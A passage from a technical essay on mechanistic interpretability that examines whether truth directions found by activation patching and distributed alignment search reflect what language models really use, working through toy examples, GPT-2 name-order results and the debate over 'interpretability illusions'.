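| Factual truth, (1, 0) | +1 |
| Honesty towards the user, (0, 1) | −1.2 |
| General, (0.71, 0.71) | −0.14 |

The order matches their results, since the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Training doesn't favor a component that responds to truth in general unless it helps the model predict text.

The questions were all factual, which favours directions from factual datasets. A general direction might do better on a test that mixes facts, ethics and sycophancy. Ying and colleagues also do not report results for random directions of the same length, a comparison that matters when the effects are this small. So their result is evidence against using this direction to steer factual answers, but not against every general truth direction.

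### Paths the model does not normally use

An intervention can also change the output in a way the model never does on its own. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) give the example of a network that copies its input x. The network has three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second plus the third. The first value varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0, so they call it dormant.

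Suppose we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0) scaled to length 1. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch produces this output by using variation in the first value to raise the second from 0 to 2. The third value, which normally carries x to the output, stays at 1, so the patch only appears to have found where the network stores x.

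Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small with sentences like "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which optimises a direction for its effect on the output, to look for a direction that encodes which name came first. They patched at the last token in layer 8, first inside the MLP and then in the residual stream. A 100% reduction in the logit difference makes the two names equally likely on average.

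| Patched | Reduction in logit difference | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| All of the MLP's hidden activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| All of the residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The MLP compresses 3,072 hidden values into 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activation have no later effect. Removing the learned direction's component in those dimensions eliminated most of its effect. Makelov and colleagues argue that patching the residual stream is less prone to this illusion, and they present their residual-stream direction as one the model really uses. Most experiments on truth and sentiment directions also use the residual stream.

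Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who include developers of DAS, object to the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They see these effects as facts about the geometry of activations. They apply the same test to a direction that both sides agree is faithful, (0, 0, 1) in the copying network. Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has only 20% of the original effect.

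However, this figure depends on leaving the remaining vector at its shorter length. If we rescale (0, 0.4, 0.2) to length 1, patching along it changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (1, 1.6, 1.8). The output is then 5, which is the full effect. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) leaves the same vector after rescaling, so it passes too. In this network, the test gives either a false alarm or no alarm, depending on the scaling. Wu and colleagues are right that the test alone can't establish whether the model uses both directions alike.

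They also consider 4.2% of changed predictions a failure to find any relevant structure, since GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these sentences right. Makelov and colleagues prefer the logit difference because several components often share a task, and three that each moved it by about half would together reverse the prediction. Their preference seems reasonable, but neither measure explains why one direction in the MLP has an effect of 46.7% when the whole activation's is −8%.

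In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) make this comparison the main control. They always patch the whole activation at the same site, which requires no training. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the difference between two activations is (3, 4) and the gradient is (1, −0.5), the first part has an effect of 3 and the second −2, so the whole has an effect of 1. The first part has a larger effect than the whole only because the second part changes the output in the opposite direction.

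A method that rewards larger effects tends to select such parts. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on film reviews built from the templates of Tigges and colleagues, DAS found a direction just before the output whose effect was three times that of replacing the whole input. Training DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, instead of maximising its own effect, removed most of the excess across 14 models. In the original sentiment study, the DAS direction scored 109.8% at its best layer, while patching the whole layer scores exactly 100%.

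The residual-stream direction for names also has a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% versus 123.6%). The model may store the order of the names in this direction, but the direction's full effect is not evidence of how much the model normally uses it.

In a swap test, a direction optimised for its effect at B has an unfair advantage at B over a direction from A. This is a reason to use mean-difference directions, which are computed without using the model's output.

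Comparing the patch with one that replaces the whole activation would not reveal the problem in the copying network, because both patches give an output of 5. Another check is whether the patched activation resembles any that real inputs produce. The activation (3, 2, 1) does not, because its second value is 2 and every input makes that value 0.

### Effects from another part of the vector

A vector from A can also work at B because later components respond to a part of it that is unrelated to B's truth direction. One can test for this by splitting A's direction into a part along B's direction and a perpendicular remainder, then adding each part separately.

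Suppose B's direction is (1, 0), A's is (0.6, 0.8), and the gradient at B is (0.8, 0.4). Adding one unit of either direction has an effect of 0.8, but only 0.48 of A's effect comes from the part it shares with B's direction. The other 0.32 comes from the remainder, which might represent truth in another format, or might make the word "TRUE" more likely whatever the statement is.

Prompts with different answer words can help distinguish these explanations. If the model has to answer "A" for true and "B" for false in half of the prompts, and the reverse in the other half, a vector that only promotes one answer word will not consistently favour the answer for true.

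Finding which components produce the effect also helps. Tanyel and Ayvaz freeze the attention patterns in later layers, so that a patch cannot change which tokens those layers attend to. Inside the network, patches found with DAS often had a larger effect than patching the whole activation, and most of the excess depended on changes in attention. If freezing attention removes the effect of A's vector at B but not the effect of B's own vector, the two vectors work through different paths, even if they change the answer equally when attention is not frozen.

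Negated statements can also test whether a vector represents truth or a close association, such as the one between Paris and France. Adding a truth vector to "The city of Paris is not in France." should make the model more likely to label the statement true. Adding an association vector should make the model more likely to label it false, if later layers combine the association with "not". Marks and Tegmark intervened only on affirmative statements about Spanish words, where both kinds of vector would shift the answer the same way.
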